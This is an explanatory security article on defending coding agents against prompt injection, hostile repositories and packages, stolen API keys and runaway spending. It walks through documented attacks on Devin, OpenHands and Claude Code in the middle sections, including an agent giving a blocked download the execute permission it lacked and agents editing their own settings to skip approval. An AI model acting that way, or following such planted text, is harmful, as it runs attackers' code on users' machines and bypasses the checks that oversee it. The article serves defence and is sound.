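# Securing coding agents against hostile downloads, stolen API keys and runaway spending

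## What a coding agent can do on a computer, and what can go wrong

A coding agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read files, browse the web and run commands to do software work. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Cursor and GitHub Copilot. A developer types a request such as "fix the failing tests", and the agent looks through the project, edits files, runs the tests and reports back, often after dozens of steps the developer didn't specify. This requires roughly the same access the developer has. The agent also reads a lot of text written by strangers. An attacker who plants instructions where the agent will read them can end up running code on the developer's machine, which usually holds keys to services that charge by use.

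### The loop

A language model on its own only turns text into more text, so it can't open a file. Florida Atlantic University's *Harnesses & the Agent Loop* defines an agent with the formula agent = model + harness. The harness is the program around the model that passes its requests to the tools and applies the permission rules. UT Austin's lecture slides, *Coding agent fundamentals*, give Claude Code as an example of a harness and Claude Fable 5 as an example of a model. People tend to use one name for both, which makes it hard to tell whether a given protection is in the model or the harness.

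Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how the two work together in OpenAI's agent, and other agents follow much the same steps:

1. The harness puts its standing instructions, a list of the available tools and the user's request into one text, the prompt, and sends it to the model.
2. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a piece of text naming a tool and the inputs for it.
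3. If it is a tool call, the harness checks its permission rules and then runs the tool, refuses, or shows the user a permission prompt (a request to approve this one action).
4. The harness adds the tool's output to the prompt and sends the whole, now longer, text back to the model.

The cycle repeats until the model's reply contains no tool request. In an example from the programmer Simon Willison, the model outputs a request for the weather in San Francisco, the harness extracts the request and executes it, and the next prompt contains the temperature. A coding agent has a dozen or more such tools. The most powerful ones run code, typically by passing a command to the shell, the program that runs text commands on a computer.

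So the model never accesses the disk directly. Everything it does to the machine goes through step 3, which is why much of the security work happens there or in the operating system below it.

### Whose rights a command has

The operating system runs a program under the account of the person who started it, and anything that program starts runs under the same account. This is also true of a harness. It starts a shell, the shell starts the command, and the command can open any file the developer can. UT Austin shows a single typed request to Codex starting six separate processes for searches, test runs and code checks. Nothing marks those processes as coming from the model rather than the developer.

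Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* says the agent can run any command that its user could, including build tools, package managers and system utilities. In Claude Code's manual mode, the harness asks for permission before its file tools read or write outside the project folder. But Anthropic's security documentation warns that a shell command the user has approved can still write anywhere the user's account can. This matters most for install commands, which are short and familiar but may run code the user has never seen.

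A sandbox limits what a program can read, write and reach. The operating system, a container or a virtual machine enforces these limits. Without a sandbox, approving a command means trusting everything the command starts.

### Why planted text can steer an agent

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page, and the agent follows them. The attacker needs no access to the agent or to the computer. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in the CV that tells the model to approve it, and the model does. For a coding agent, the planted text might be in documentation, a bug report or a project's own files. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point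 out in *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* that a tricked coding agent runs commands, whereas a tricked chatbot produces bad text that its user can read and reject.

Older technology also mixed data with commands, and engineers mostly fixed the problem by separating the two. Telephone networks once carried control signals on the same line as voices, so a caller who whistled the right tone could operate the switch. Moving the control signals to a separate channel stopped this, as Schneier (2024) recalls in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*. In a similar fix for databases, the programmer passes the command and the visitor's input separately, so the database engine cannot interpret the input as a command.

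A language model receives the developer's request and a stranger's web page as one sequence of tokens (small units of text, often a word or part of one) and computes a likely next token from all of it. Harnesses label which parts are the user's words and which are a tool's output, and companies train their models to give those labels weight. The labels help, but they are not a hard security boundary, and neither are delimiters or written warnings, according to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026).

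*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) provides some evidence on why the labels fail. The study wrapped identical passages in different role labels and trained a simple classifier to tell, from the model's internal activity alone, which label a passage carried. It then tested text written the way users write but labelled as tool output. Across four models, the classifier put the probability of "user" at 76 to 88%, when it should have reported a tool if the label governed how the model represents the text. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the attack worked 2% of the time where this confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest. The models seem to infer who is speaking largely from the text's style or its stated source, and an attacker controls both. The four models were of moderate size (20 to 120 billion parameters), so the largest commercial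 models may not work the same way internally.

Those commercial models have become much harder to fool. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed against about 0.05% of attacks that arrived directly through chat and 3.77% of attacks hidden in content that an agent processes. Anthropic's Opus 5 did better still, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*. No attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, and attacks had a 2.0% success rate after 15 attempts on a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan. OpenAI and Anthropic have both released newer models since.

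Zero in 129 is compatible with a true rate of a little over 2%, if the scenarios are a fair sample. An attacker can also leave the same text on many pages and wait for one agent to comply. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully "solved". The later figures fit that view, because the rate has fallen but is not guaranteed to be zero.

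David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a helper that an outsider can talk into misusing its privileges. He therefore wants designers to concentrate on safeguards outside the model that limit what a fooled agent can do. NVIDIA's *From Assistant to Adversary* puts the advice more briefly: "assume prompt injection". That is probably the right starting point for anyone setting up an agent, even with a very good model, because an administrator can't know whether the model will ever be fooled but can check what would happen on the machine if it were.

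### Variables, keys and tokens

An environment variable is a named value that a running program holds and by default passes to the programs it starts. Developers use these variables for settings they don't want to write into their code, often including secrets. So if a developer loads a key into a terminal as an environment variable, an agent started from that terminal can normally read it, and so can the commands the agent runs.

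An API (application programming interface) lets other programs use a service. An API key is a secret string that lets a program use a paid service on the key owner's account. The service usually checks little besides the key, so a copy of the key works from any computer.

API providers generally bill for model use by the token, for both input and output. Agents use many tokens because each request resends the whole history (step 4 in the loop). If the first request is 10,000 tokens and every step adds 2,000, the fiftieth request is 108,000 tokens and the fifty together total 2.95 million. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn. He also explains the main remedy, prompt caching, which reuses the computation for the unchanged beginning of the prompt, so that the work grows in proportion to the length of the conversation instead of its square. Caching makes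 each step cheaper, but the loop still runs until the model stops asking for tools or reaches a limit someone has set.

### From a web page to a bill

Mara, a hypothetical developer, keeps the API key for a language model in an environment variable on her own laptop, where her coding agent runs without a sandbox. Four things have to happen before a stranger can spend her money.

1. The agent reads hostile material. Mara asks it to find out why her program misreads dates. It searches the web and opens a page where someone has planted advice to install a small helper package.
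2. Hostile code runs. The agent installs the package, and the installation starts code that the package's author wrote. That code now runs under Mara's account.
3. The code reaches credentials. It finds the API key among the variables it has inherited and sends a copy to an outside address.
4. Someone spends with the credentials. Overnight the thief runs models on Mara's account, a practice that goes by the name of LLMjacking. The requests carry a valid key, so the provider serves them and charges her.

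OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes attacks of this sort with two terms from older security work. The attacker needs a source, which is a way to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. Mara's agent has the open web for a source and an unrestricted shell for a sink. Take away either and this attack fails, though an agent that can't read anything from outside or run anything isn't much use to her. In practice she has to weaken several links at once:

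| Link | What acts on it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads hostile material | A model trained to resist injection; narrower tasks and fewer outside sources | Some planted text gets through |
| Hostile code runs | Checks on packages, repositories and plug-ins before installation; approval of commands by the user or a classifier | The reviewer approves a harmful command |
| The code reaches credentials | A sandbox; egress control, which limits the outside addresses a program may connect to; a credential proxy, a separate program that holds the key so that the agent never sees it | Some tools run outside the sandbox, or a key remains inside it |
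| Someone spends with the credentials | A hard spend limit, at which the provider starts refusing requests; cancelling the key | The thief spends up to the limit, or until the owner notices |

The top two rows depend largely on judgement, by a model or a person. Claude Code, for instance, uses a separate model call to read most web pages and gives the main model only the answer, not the raw text. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* recommends specific requests because very broad ones make it easier for hidden text to mislead the agent. In auto mode, where Claude Code now normally starts, a classifier reviews most actions in the user's place. These measures make trouble less likely.

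The defenses in the bottom two rows can work even after the model has been thoroughly fooled. Anthropic says that a hijacked agent inside Claude Code's sandbox can't steal the user's login keys or contact the attacker's server. This protection extends only to what the sandbox covers. Bolin writes that Codex's sandbox applies to the shell tool that Codex provides, while tools that the user adds from other suppliers have to enforce their own limits. Whether an agent is sandboxed therefore has to be checked for each tool.

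The links don't always come in this order, or together. An agent can leak a key without running hostile code if planted text persuades it to send the secret itself, which is how the file-leaking trials by Ye and colleagues worked. People also install malicious packages by hand. Keys can leak without agents too, for example when a developer accidentally publishes one with some code, and a thief who finds it there needs none of the earlier steps. Agents can also overspend without a thief. One that retries a failing task all night, resending its history each time, can run up a large bill on a secure laptop, so Mara would need a spending limit even if her agent never opened a web page.

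## How a web page can lead an agent to run a hostile download

The first two steps in Mara's story, where the agent reads hostile material and then runs hostile code, have happened in public tests of real products. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who blogs at Embrace The Red as wunderwuzzi, has run many of these tests. He puts up a website, gives an agent an ordinary task that takes it there, and records what the agent does. He publishes the agent's actions in order, so defenders can see where something could have stopped the attack.

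### Devin and the support tool

Devin is a coding agent that Cognition markets as an AI software engineer. It runs on its own machine instead of the developer's laptop and can work on a task unattended. Embrace The Red's *I Spent $500 To Test Devin AI For Prompt Injection* describes what happened when Rehberger, who had paid $500 for a month's access, asked Devin to look into an issue (a bug report or request) on the code-hosting site GitHub. Each step below comes with a control that would have stopped it.

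1. Devin read the issue, which mentioned a support tool that might help with debugging, and followed a link to a page on another site. A network allowlist, which names the only outside addresses a machine may connect to, would have stopped Devin here.
2. It clicked the download link on that page. The allowlist would have blocked this too. So would a harness that asks the user before saving a program from an unfamiliar site, provided the user said no.
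3. It tried to run the program and got a "permission denied" error, because nobody had yet marked the file as one that may run. This ordinary operating-system default did stop the attack, for a moment.
4. Devin opened a second terminal, gave the file the missing permission and ran it again. A permission prompt would have had a good chance here, since the request was plainly to launch an unknown download.
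5. The program connected to Rehberger's server, and from there he could run commands on Devin's machine. Egress control would have blocked the connection even at this late stage.

Step 4 matters most when designing a setup. Coding agents spend much of their time getting past errors, and a permission error looks much like a missing library or a failed build. If the agent has the rights to remove a block, the block will probably only delay it, so the block has to sit somewhere the agent's account can't change it.

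Sending Devin to an outside site made the attack more reliable, but Rehberger found that Devin would also follow fairly complex instructions written directly on GitHub. Most developers would include GitHub in an allowlist, so some planted text would still reach the agent. The allowlist would, however, have kept Devin from reaching Rehberger's download page and his server.

In early runs, Devin disconnected and cancelled the program fairly quickly, but this gave little protection. Rehberger set up his server to act the moment the program connected, and he concluded that secrets could leave within a few milliseconds, before any cancellation. A person watching the session would also have been too slow. The only reliable defense at that point is for the machine to hold no valuable secrets or to have no way to send them out. A follow-up post, Embrace The Red's *How Devin AI Can Leak Your Secrets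 via Multiple Means* (2025), covers other ways secrets can leave the same machine.

Often nobody is watching the agent work. Rehberger repeated the attack with a task sent from Slack, a workplace chat program, asking Devin to research a website. Devin ran the hostile program with no one following its steps.

He reported all this to Cognition on 6 April 2025. The company acknowledged the report a few days later, then left his questions about a fix unanswered for more than 120 days, and he published in August. His report had come with six recommendations:

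- Ask the user to approve sensitive actions through a separate channel, without relying on the model's behaviour or on confirmations in the chat.
- Block outbound connections by default.
- Watch for prompt injection when Devin visits untrusted sites or downloads programs.
- Advise customers to install endpoint protection, which is software that looks for malicious activity on a machine.
- Warn customers against connecting Devin to a company's private network.
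- Warn them that an attacker could obtain any secret on Devin's machine.

Blocking outbound connections would have been the most effective defense against this attack, because steps 1, 2 and 5 all depend on them. It also places the greatest burden on the user, since an agent that can't reach the web can't look up documentation. The separate approval channel is less of a burden. It is needed because a hijacked model also controls what appears in the chat, and a confirmation there gives no protection if the model can produce it or talk its way past it.

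### The same trick on other agents

Rehberger had first made this attack work in October 2024, a few days after Anthropic released computer use, a test feature that let Claude operate a desktop through screenshots and commands. Claude resisted his first attempts because the addresses were untrusted. According to Embrace The Red's *ZombAIs*, a single sentence planted on a web page then worked. Claude downloaded the program, searched for the file when it couldn't find it on the disk, changed its permissions and ran it. Anthropic's documentation already warned users about this kind of risk.

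The following March, Rehberger tried the same planted text on OpenHands, an agent from All Hands AI, changing only the program the text pointed to. The attack worked again, according to Embrace The Red's *ZombAI Exploit with OpenHands*, even though the user had only asked the agent to open a website. He reported the problem to All Hands AI on 13 March. The company acknowledged his report on 30 March but didn't reply when he asked again in June, and he published his findings on 10 August 2025. All Hands AI already told people who ran OpenHands on their own computers to run it in a container. That limits the attacker to what is inside the container, but any code and keys there are still exposed. Rehberger also suggested that OpenHands should ask before running terminal commands and that users should limit outbound connections with a firewall.

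A sentence written for one company's agent worked on another's five months later, so the problem was wider than a bug in one product. *The Summer of Johann* (Willison, 2025) summarises fifteen of Rehberger's reports from the first half of August 2025, covering tools including Codex, Cursor, Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and Google's agent Jules. In two of the reports, planted text could lead the agent to edit its own settings so that further commands no longer needed approval. The control for that case is to keep the harness's settings where the agent can't write to them.

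Vendors fixed some of the problems, but many others remained unfixed after 90 or 120 days. Willison's impression was that fixing most of these would have made the tools much less useful. That seems right for Devin. A company can repair a faulty address check without anyone noticing, but preventing an agent from downloading and running things would greatly limit what it can do.

### Claude Code in auto mode

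In those earlier tests, the agents ran a stranger's program more or less on request. By August 2026, Claude Code with the model Opus 5 refused to do so, and Rehberger designed his next test around that refusal.

On 14 August, Anthropic started making auto mode, with its reviewing classifier, the default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against its models in auto mode in a test it commissioned. Cat Wu of Anthropic had earlier said on stage that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack", as quoted in Willison's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Rehberger tested auto mode against a purpose-built attack and published the result on 26 August in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (wunderwuzzi, 2026).

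A user asked Claude Code to summarise a website that posed as a small archive of notebook records. The site offered the records as a download, along with a program for reading them. Claude refused to run that program and wrote its own tool instead, but when Claude ran the tool, it loaded hostile code from the downloaded folder.

That code downloaded another program, contacted Rehberger's server and opened the computer's calculator, the usual harmless way to show that an attacker could have run anything. According to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*, he tested three variants five times each and succeeded in 60 to 80% of runs. In one variant, the hostile code started a second Claude Code session, which had its own tools and wrote files into the home folder.

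| Step | Control that bears on it |
|---|---|
| Claude downloads files from an unfamiliar site | A network allowlist, unless the user has added the site in order to get the summary |
| Claude refuses to run the supplied program | None needed, because the model's judgement worked |
| Claude runs its own tool among the downloaded files | A rule that keeps execution out of folders with untrusted files; a sandbox, which confines the hostile code but may still let it run |
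| The hostile code fetches more code and contacts a server | Egress control |
| The hostile code can read the user's files and keys | A sandbox that shuts it out of the home folder; keys stored somewhere else |
| In a few runs, Claude tries to stop the hostile program and auto mode refuses | A person or monitoring system outside the session that can shut the machine down |

The first row is less reassuring than it looks, because the user had named the site and would probably have approved a prompt asking whether to connect to it. An allowlist would have helped with the later connections, which went to addresses the user had never mentioned.

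The last row covers a few runs in which Claude noticed that the machine was compromised and tried to end the hostile process, but auto mode denied the command. Willison (2026), in a post also titled *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, pointed out that the classifier had allowed the process to start and then blocked the attempt to stop it. Crosley, in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, offers a plausible explanation: clean-up commands closely resemble the destructive ones the classifier is meant to catch. Whatever the cause, an owner can't count on the agent to repair the damage. Stopping the process also doesn't recover stolen data, and Gridinsoft's *Claude Code Auto Mode*, from a security company's blog, notes that closing the terminal has no effect on a credential someone has copied.

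Rehberger advised running unattended agents in a container, a virtual machine or an operating-system sandbox. He also advised restricting their outbound network traffic, monitoring them, and keeping home folders, login keys and cloud credentials out of their reach. Willison agreed that a sandbox is the only safe way to run an agent that might attract an attacker.

### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic told Rehberger that the behaviour works as designed. According to Crosley, it closed his report as "Informative" rather than treating the finding as a vulnerability to fix. In Rehberger's paraphrase, the company offers auto mode for convenience, and its classifier works on a best-effort basis with no guarantee of security.

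The wording is his, and Anthropic hasn't confirmed it in public as far as the press coverage shows. The Next Web reported in early September that The Register, a technology news site, had asked the company for comment and got no answer. Crosley also credits Anthropic with the point that the real boundary is operating-system isolation together with egress control, while The Next Web presents this as Rehberger's own reading. The difference hardly matters in practice, because Anthropic separately argues on its engineering blog for setting a hard boundary in the environment, with sandboxes, virtual machines, file limits and egress controls. In announcing the new default, the company also conceded that auto mode "does not eliminate risk" and still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

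Rehberger sees the zero in the commissioned test and the reply to his report as mixed messages. Crosley thinks the two are compatible, but that Anthropic should never have marketed the zero as a property of the product. Crosley's view seems fairer to the company. Still, customers who had seen the zero and were running Claude Code on a laptop with many keys most needed the reply, and they had to learn of it from a researcher's blog.

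### Planted instructions and hostile files

Some readers objected that the August attack wasn't prompt injection. Anthropic's definition of the term requires inserted text that manipulates the assistant's instructions. The Devin case fits that definition because text on the attacker's page pointed Devin to a program, which Devin then ran. In the August case, the site had no text instructing Claude to write its own tool or to run it among the downloaded files. A commenter called hyperpape made this point on Lobste.rs, a discussion site for programmers. Willison accepted it in an update on 30 August and called the method a "confused environment attack".

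Others said much the same in Recursing's Hacker News thread, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*. One called the attack a trojan (a harmful program disguised as a harmless one) aimed at Claude's habits. Another thought it would work just as well in manual mode, or on a person who ran a simple script in the same folder.

Rehberger doesn't really dispute the facts behind the objection. He says the attack contains no instructions for the model and only "makes the malicious path the one worth pursuing". The attacker's description of the archive did give Claude a reason to open it, but no text contained an instruction to take the step that did the harm. Whether to call this prompt injection is mostly a matter of taste.

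The distinction matters for choosing defenses because several common ones look for instructions. In auto mode, Anthropic scans web pages, files and tool outputs for attempts to hijack the model, and adds a warning to Claude's context when it finds one. This attack contained no command to find. The classifier also checks whether each action fits the user's request, and every action did, because downloading and decoding the records are sensible steps towards a summary. Training a model to give less weight to outside text doesn't help much either. The role confusion that Ye and colleagues measured may explain why Devin obeyed a web page, but in August Claude treated the supplied program as untrusted and still ran the attacker's code.

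Crosley argues that to catch the attack, a reviewer would have to remember what the agent had downloaded earlier and work out which files the new tool would load. A classifier that sees enough of the session could in principle do this, but it is much harder than recognising a command that deletes a disk. A human would face the same difficulty with an innocent-looking permission prompt. A malware scan of the downloaded folder might have helped, but Rehberger had disguised the hostile code.

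So the safer controls are ones that don't have to recognise the attack. NVIDIA's red team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, lists network egress controls as mandatory for agents because they prevent data theft and remote access "without additional exploits". It also lists blocking file writes outside the agent's working folder as mandatory. Both controls apply whether the hostile code arrived through a planted sentence or a booby-trapped folder. One of the Hacker News commenters said the attack in the August test would have been comparatively harmless inside a sandbox, even with every approval switched off.

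### What fifteen runs can show

Crosley's exact counts for the three variants are three successes in five runs, three in five, and four in five. These samples are so small that, if every run had the same independent chance of success, three in five would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Pooling the variants gives ten in fifteen and a range of roughly 38% to 88%, but this assumes the variants are equally effective, which nobody knows. The gap between 60% and 80% is a difference of one run, so it doesn't show that one variant works better than another.

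More runs would narrow those ranges but wouldn't show how likely an attack is on an ordinary day, which depends mostly on how often the agent encounters a page like this one. Gridinsoft notes that Rehberger published a controlled demonstration that was not tied to any known campaign against ordinary users. One Hacker News commenter was surprised not to see such attacks in the wild, and another replied that they may be happening without anyone knowing.

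Rehberger has spent years on these systems and designed the site around Claude's behaviour, so a careless criminal would probably do worse. He calls his results "representative for a motivated attack, but not comprehensive". Still, a motivated attacker can study Claude just as he did. Everyone gets the same model, as another Hacker News commenter observed, so what an attacker learns about its behaviour on one machine is useful against all the others.

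This also explains how zero in 720 and ten in fifteen can both be correct. The commissioned test ran a fixed set of 72 scenarios ten times each, using attacks that the testers had optimised against an older model, Opus 4.7. Its result is evidence about adversaries who reuse prepared attacks on a new model. Rehberger built one attack specifically for the product he was testing, so his result is evidence about an adversary who adapts to the target. A company that expects someone to target it specifically should give more weight to Rehberger's result, even though it is statistically weaker.

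Even a single success is enough to show that, in August 2026, a web page could get code running on the machine while Claude Code was in its default mode. Rehberger's demonstration on Devin also shows that the attack was possible, but not how often it would work, because Rehberger gives no success rate.

More than one researcher has also shown this. In 2026 the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, demonstrated code execution through both Claude Code and Codex, using several models, including Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The user only had to ask the agent to assess the code of a third-party library, a job the vendors advertise. The attack used planted instructions, so it is closer to the Devin case than to the August one.

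### What Cognition and Anthropic have changed

Cognition now offers a control that addresses part of Rehberger's report. According to its documentation, administrators can create security profiles for Devin, which can include an allowlist of the destinations that a session's machine may reach. An enterprise can make a profile compulsory for all its teams. A strict allowlist would have stopped the 2025 attack at the first click away from GitHub. But a profile restricts only what someone has configured it to restrict, whereas Rehberger had asked for connections to be blocked by default. It isn't clear whether his report prompted the feature.

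*Devin Agent Security Risks*, an undated scorecard by the security company Adversa AI, sharply criticizes the default configuration for having no approval step for actions and no filter on what Devin reads. Devin hides secrets in its chat display, but they can still leak through the shell and the browser. Anyone responsible for a Devin installation should therefore check which profile applies to it before assuming that the old attack no longer works.

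Anthropic tightened Claude Code's auto mode in two releases in the week after Rehberger's post, according to Crosley's review of the release notes. Version 2.1.257, released on 1 September, no longer automatically approves attempts to fetch a cloud machine's credentials, get around limits on outbound traffic or reach into other customers' systems, unless the user's configuration marks these as expected. It also prompts the user once, before the agent first reads a file outside its working folders, and a setting can block such reads instead. Version 2.1.259, released a day later, added an option for unattended machines that makes the harness deny anything that would otherwise need a person's approval.

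These are improvements, and the unattended option is worth switching on wherever nobody is there to answer prompts. It is uncertain whether any of them would stop the August attack, and there is no claim in the release notes that they would. The attack succeeded because none of its actions looked wrong. It made ordinary outbound connections, which may or may not count as getting around a limit under the new rule. It is also unclear from the notes whether the question about outside files applies when a program the agent has started reads them, as the hostile code would.

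On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans.

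## Checking the repositories, packages and plug-ins an agent installs

Setting up a project often involves running code written by strangers, even when a coding agent does it. Most software depends on packages, which are bundles of code that other people publish on a registry, such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python. A package manager downloads the packages a project lists and everything those packages depend on, which can easily total hundreds. Some packages have an install script, a program that runs on the user's machine to finish the set-up. *Secure installs*, a page in the documentation for Python's package manager, pip, warns that by default an install involves "running arbitrary code".

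Developers risked installing hostile code long before agents existed, but agents take this risk more often and with less human oversight. When asked to get a project running, an agent reads the set-up notes, installs what they list and, if something fails, tries any fix given in the error message. The user approves none of these steps individually unless the harness shows a permission prompt.

### Two demonstrations

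In *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* (25 June 2026), Hall and Engelbrecht of 0DIN, Mozilla's AI security group, describe testing Claude Code on a repository (a shared folder of project code) that looked like an ordinary deployment tool. A user asked Claude Code to get it running. Claude installed the listed packages, tried the program and got an error message saying it needed initialising first. It then ran the command given in the message. That command started a script that fetched a line of text from an outside source and executed it, which gave the researchers a shell with all the developer's rights. An attacker could spread the link through job posts or tutorials, according to SecurityWeek's *Researchers Demo New Claude Code Attack Using Harmless-Looking Repositories*.

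Hall and Engelbrecht stress that the repository held no malicious code. The final command was stored outside it, so they could change the command at any time and a scan of the repository's files wouldn't find it. But the repository did contain the script that ran whatever it fetched, and a careful reviewer might well have objected to that. Hall and Engelbrecht want agents to show users everything a set-up command will run, including the scripts it calls and anything those scripts fetch. Until agents do that, they advise developers to treat the set-up instructions in an unfamiliar repository as untrusted code. They don't report how often the attack succeeded.

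NVIDIA presented a similar test at the Black Hat security conference in August 2025. Its researchers created a fake data-analysis library and planted a GitHub issue asking the reader to run a command that downloaded hostile code. Anthropic's computer use demo ran the command. Cursor refused and warned the user of the danger. The researchers then put the download inside a fake Python package and opened a pull request (a proposed code change) that added the package to the project's dependencies. When a user asked Cursor to review the open pull requests, it installed the dependencies to test the change, and the hostile code ran.

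The test assumed that Cursor's auto-run feature was on. The user had asked only for a review, but testing a change properly usually means running it as well as reading it. Cursor could recognise a dangerous command when it was written out, but not when the same danger was inside a package, where it looked like routine work.

### Two real thefts

Nx, a tool for building large software projects, is installed about six million times a week. According to Strumpflohner, in *S1ngularity*, an attacker used a stolen publishing credential to release malicious versions on npm on 26 August 2025. The install script in these versions collected secrets from the user's machine and posted them in a public repository on the user's own GitHub account. Strumpflohner says the releases were live for four hours. Kurmi (2025), in *s1ngularity*, says about five hours and twenty minutes, but seems to count until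 the Nx team shut out the compromised account, about an hour after npm removed the releases.

Those few hours were enough to leak the secrets of more than 1,700 users, according to Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath*. GitGuardian's *The Nx s1ngularity Attack* (2025) found 2,349 distinct secrets from 1,079 systems. OpenAI keys were among the most common types, and half of the secrets still worked when GitGuardian checked them.

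The malware also tried to use any coding agent it found on the machine to search for interesting files. This usually failed, although it attracted a lot of attention. Wiz found that about half the victims had such a tool, and that the search succeeded in under a quarter of cases. GitGuardian counted 95 successes on 366 systems, and some of the models had refused to help. The theft didn't need an agent, because ordinary code had already taken the environment variables and the GitHub and npm access tokens. Some victims hadn't chosen to install anything. Kurmi reports that an Nx extension for code editors automatically downloaded and ran the newest version of Nx to check the version number.

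The other theft involved plug-ins for JetBrains code editors. In *Multiple JetBrains IDE plugins caught stealing AI keys*, Makari identified at least 15 malicious plug-ins, published under seven vendor accounts between October 2025 and June 2026. They posed as AI coding assistants and worked as advertised. To use one, a developer had to paste in an API key for a service such as OpenAI or DeepSeek. As soon as the developer saved the key, the plug-in sent a copy to the attacker's server. Makari suspects that the operators resold the keys.

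Together, the plug-ins had close to 70,000 installs, but Makari warns that vendors can easily inflate such counts. Two plug-ins with release dates of 9 and 10 June account for about 53,000 of those installs. If the dates are right, the two reached that number within about a week, which makes inflation seem likely. The number of stolen keys is unknown.

JetBrains (2026) received reports on 16 June, removed the plug-ins and remotely disabled installed copies. It said its automated checker tested for compatibility and correct use of JetBrains interfaces, and was not designed to detect malware. It also warned that the "verified vendor" badge shows who the publisher is, not that the plug-in is safe.

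None of the four attacks required an agent. A person who followed the 0DIN set-up notes, or installed NVIDIA's pull request to test it, would have run the same code. The agents made those two attacks more likely to work because they carried out the risky step as part of a larger job. So it makes sense to apply the checks below to every install on the machine, whether a person, an agent or an editor extension starts it.

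### What each check stops and what it costs

| Check | 0DIN repository | NVIDIA's pull request | Nx releases | JetBrains plug-ins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinned versions and a lockfile | No | No | Yes, in projects that nobody updated that night | No |
| Waiting period for new releases | No | Probably not | Yes | No |
| Install scripts off | No | Yes, if pip also refuses source packages | Yes | No |
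| Approved registry | No | Yes, if it is the only source | Only if it holds back new releases | Only if it covers plug-ins and the reviewer is suspicious |
| Throwaway environment | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | No |

A project can request a range of versions of a package or pin one exact version. A lockfile records the exact version of every package, including indirect dependencies, usually with a hash (a fingerprint that changes if the contents change). A lockfile would have kept many projects on a safe version of Nx, but it would not have protected the editor extension, which always fetched the newest version. It also gives little protection against a malicious pull request, which can change the dependency list and the lockfile together, so a person should review changes to either file before an agent installs from them. Pinning also adds upkeep, because known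 flaws stay in the project until someone updates the pinned versions.

With a waiting period, the package manager ignores releases younger than a chosen age. This works because researchers and security companies usually find malware quickly. *Package managers need to cool down* (2026) cites William Woodruff's review of ten attacks, eight of which gave attackers a window of less than a week. A one-day wait would have been enough to stop the Nx attack, but not to block the older JetBrains plug-ins, which had been on the marketplace for more than seven months.

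The default wait before installing a newly published release varies a lot between tools. According to Mansharof (2026), in *Recently published NPM packages may be blocked for 24 hours*, version 11 of the package manager pnpm and recent versions of Yarn wait one day, while npm doesn't wait unless the user sets a period. npm counts that period in days, but in pnpm and Yarn a bare number means minutes. This is easy to get wrong. Mansharof's own example of a seven-day wait in Yarn uses a bare 7, which would be seven minutes. The editor VS Code delays automatic extension updates by only two hours and doesn't delay new installs.

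Waiting also delays security fixes. GitHub says its update service, Dependabot, holds ordinary updates for three days but proposes security updates immediately. An engineer at The Seattle Times, writing for pnpm (2025), showed how to exempt a single version from the wait when it contains an urgent fix. That is safer than exempting a whole package, which removes the package's protection entirely, according to blog.stephane-robert.info.

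Turning off install scripts would have stopped the Nx releases even on the night of the attack. pnpm has blocked dependencies' scripts by default since January 2025, and npm has done so since version 12, as GitHub announced in *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026). Version 12 also refuses packages installed straight from a Git repository or a web address, unless the user allows them. In Python, a source package may run code while it installs, but a prebuilt one doesn't, according to *Use “pip install” safely*. pip's option to accept only prebuilt packages would have blocked the code in NVIDIA's test if the package came from a registry.

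Some packages need their install scripts, for example to compile a component for the user's machine, so someone has to approve those individually. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) says npm saves the approvals in the project's own package list. An agent can normally edit that file and might do so to fix a failed build, much as Devin gave a blocked download the permission it lacked. A person should therefore review any new approval. npm also still runs the project's own scripts, so blocking packages' install scripts by default offers little protection when the whole repository comes from a stranger. A malicious package is also still unsafe with its install scripts blocked, because its other code can run when the developer starts the program.

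An approved registry is a company's own store of packages, containing only those it has accepted. It would have kept out NVIDIA's fake package, provided the machine could install from nowhere else. Nx would have been on almost any approved list, so the registry would also have needed a waiting period for new releases. Cloudsmith's *How to configure time for cooldown policies* notes that a registry can enforce the wait centrally, which means an agent can't change it by editing a project. The company has to maintain the list and remove bad releases itself, and developers have to wait for additions. After an npm compromise in September 2025, an advisory on GCVE, a vulnerability database, told operators of private registries to purge the malicious versions from their caches.

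Signatures offer limited protection. The Nx team recognised the forged releases because they lacked provenance, a signed record of where a package was built, but npm installed them anyway. pnpm has a setting that refuses a release with weaker publishing evidence than earlier ones. It would probably have blocked the Nx releases, but not a set of malicious packages from May 2026, which carried valid provenance because the attacker had taken over the real publishing process.

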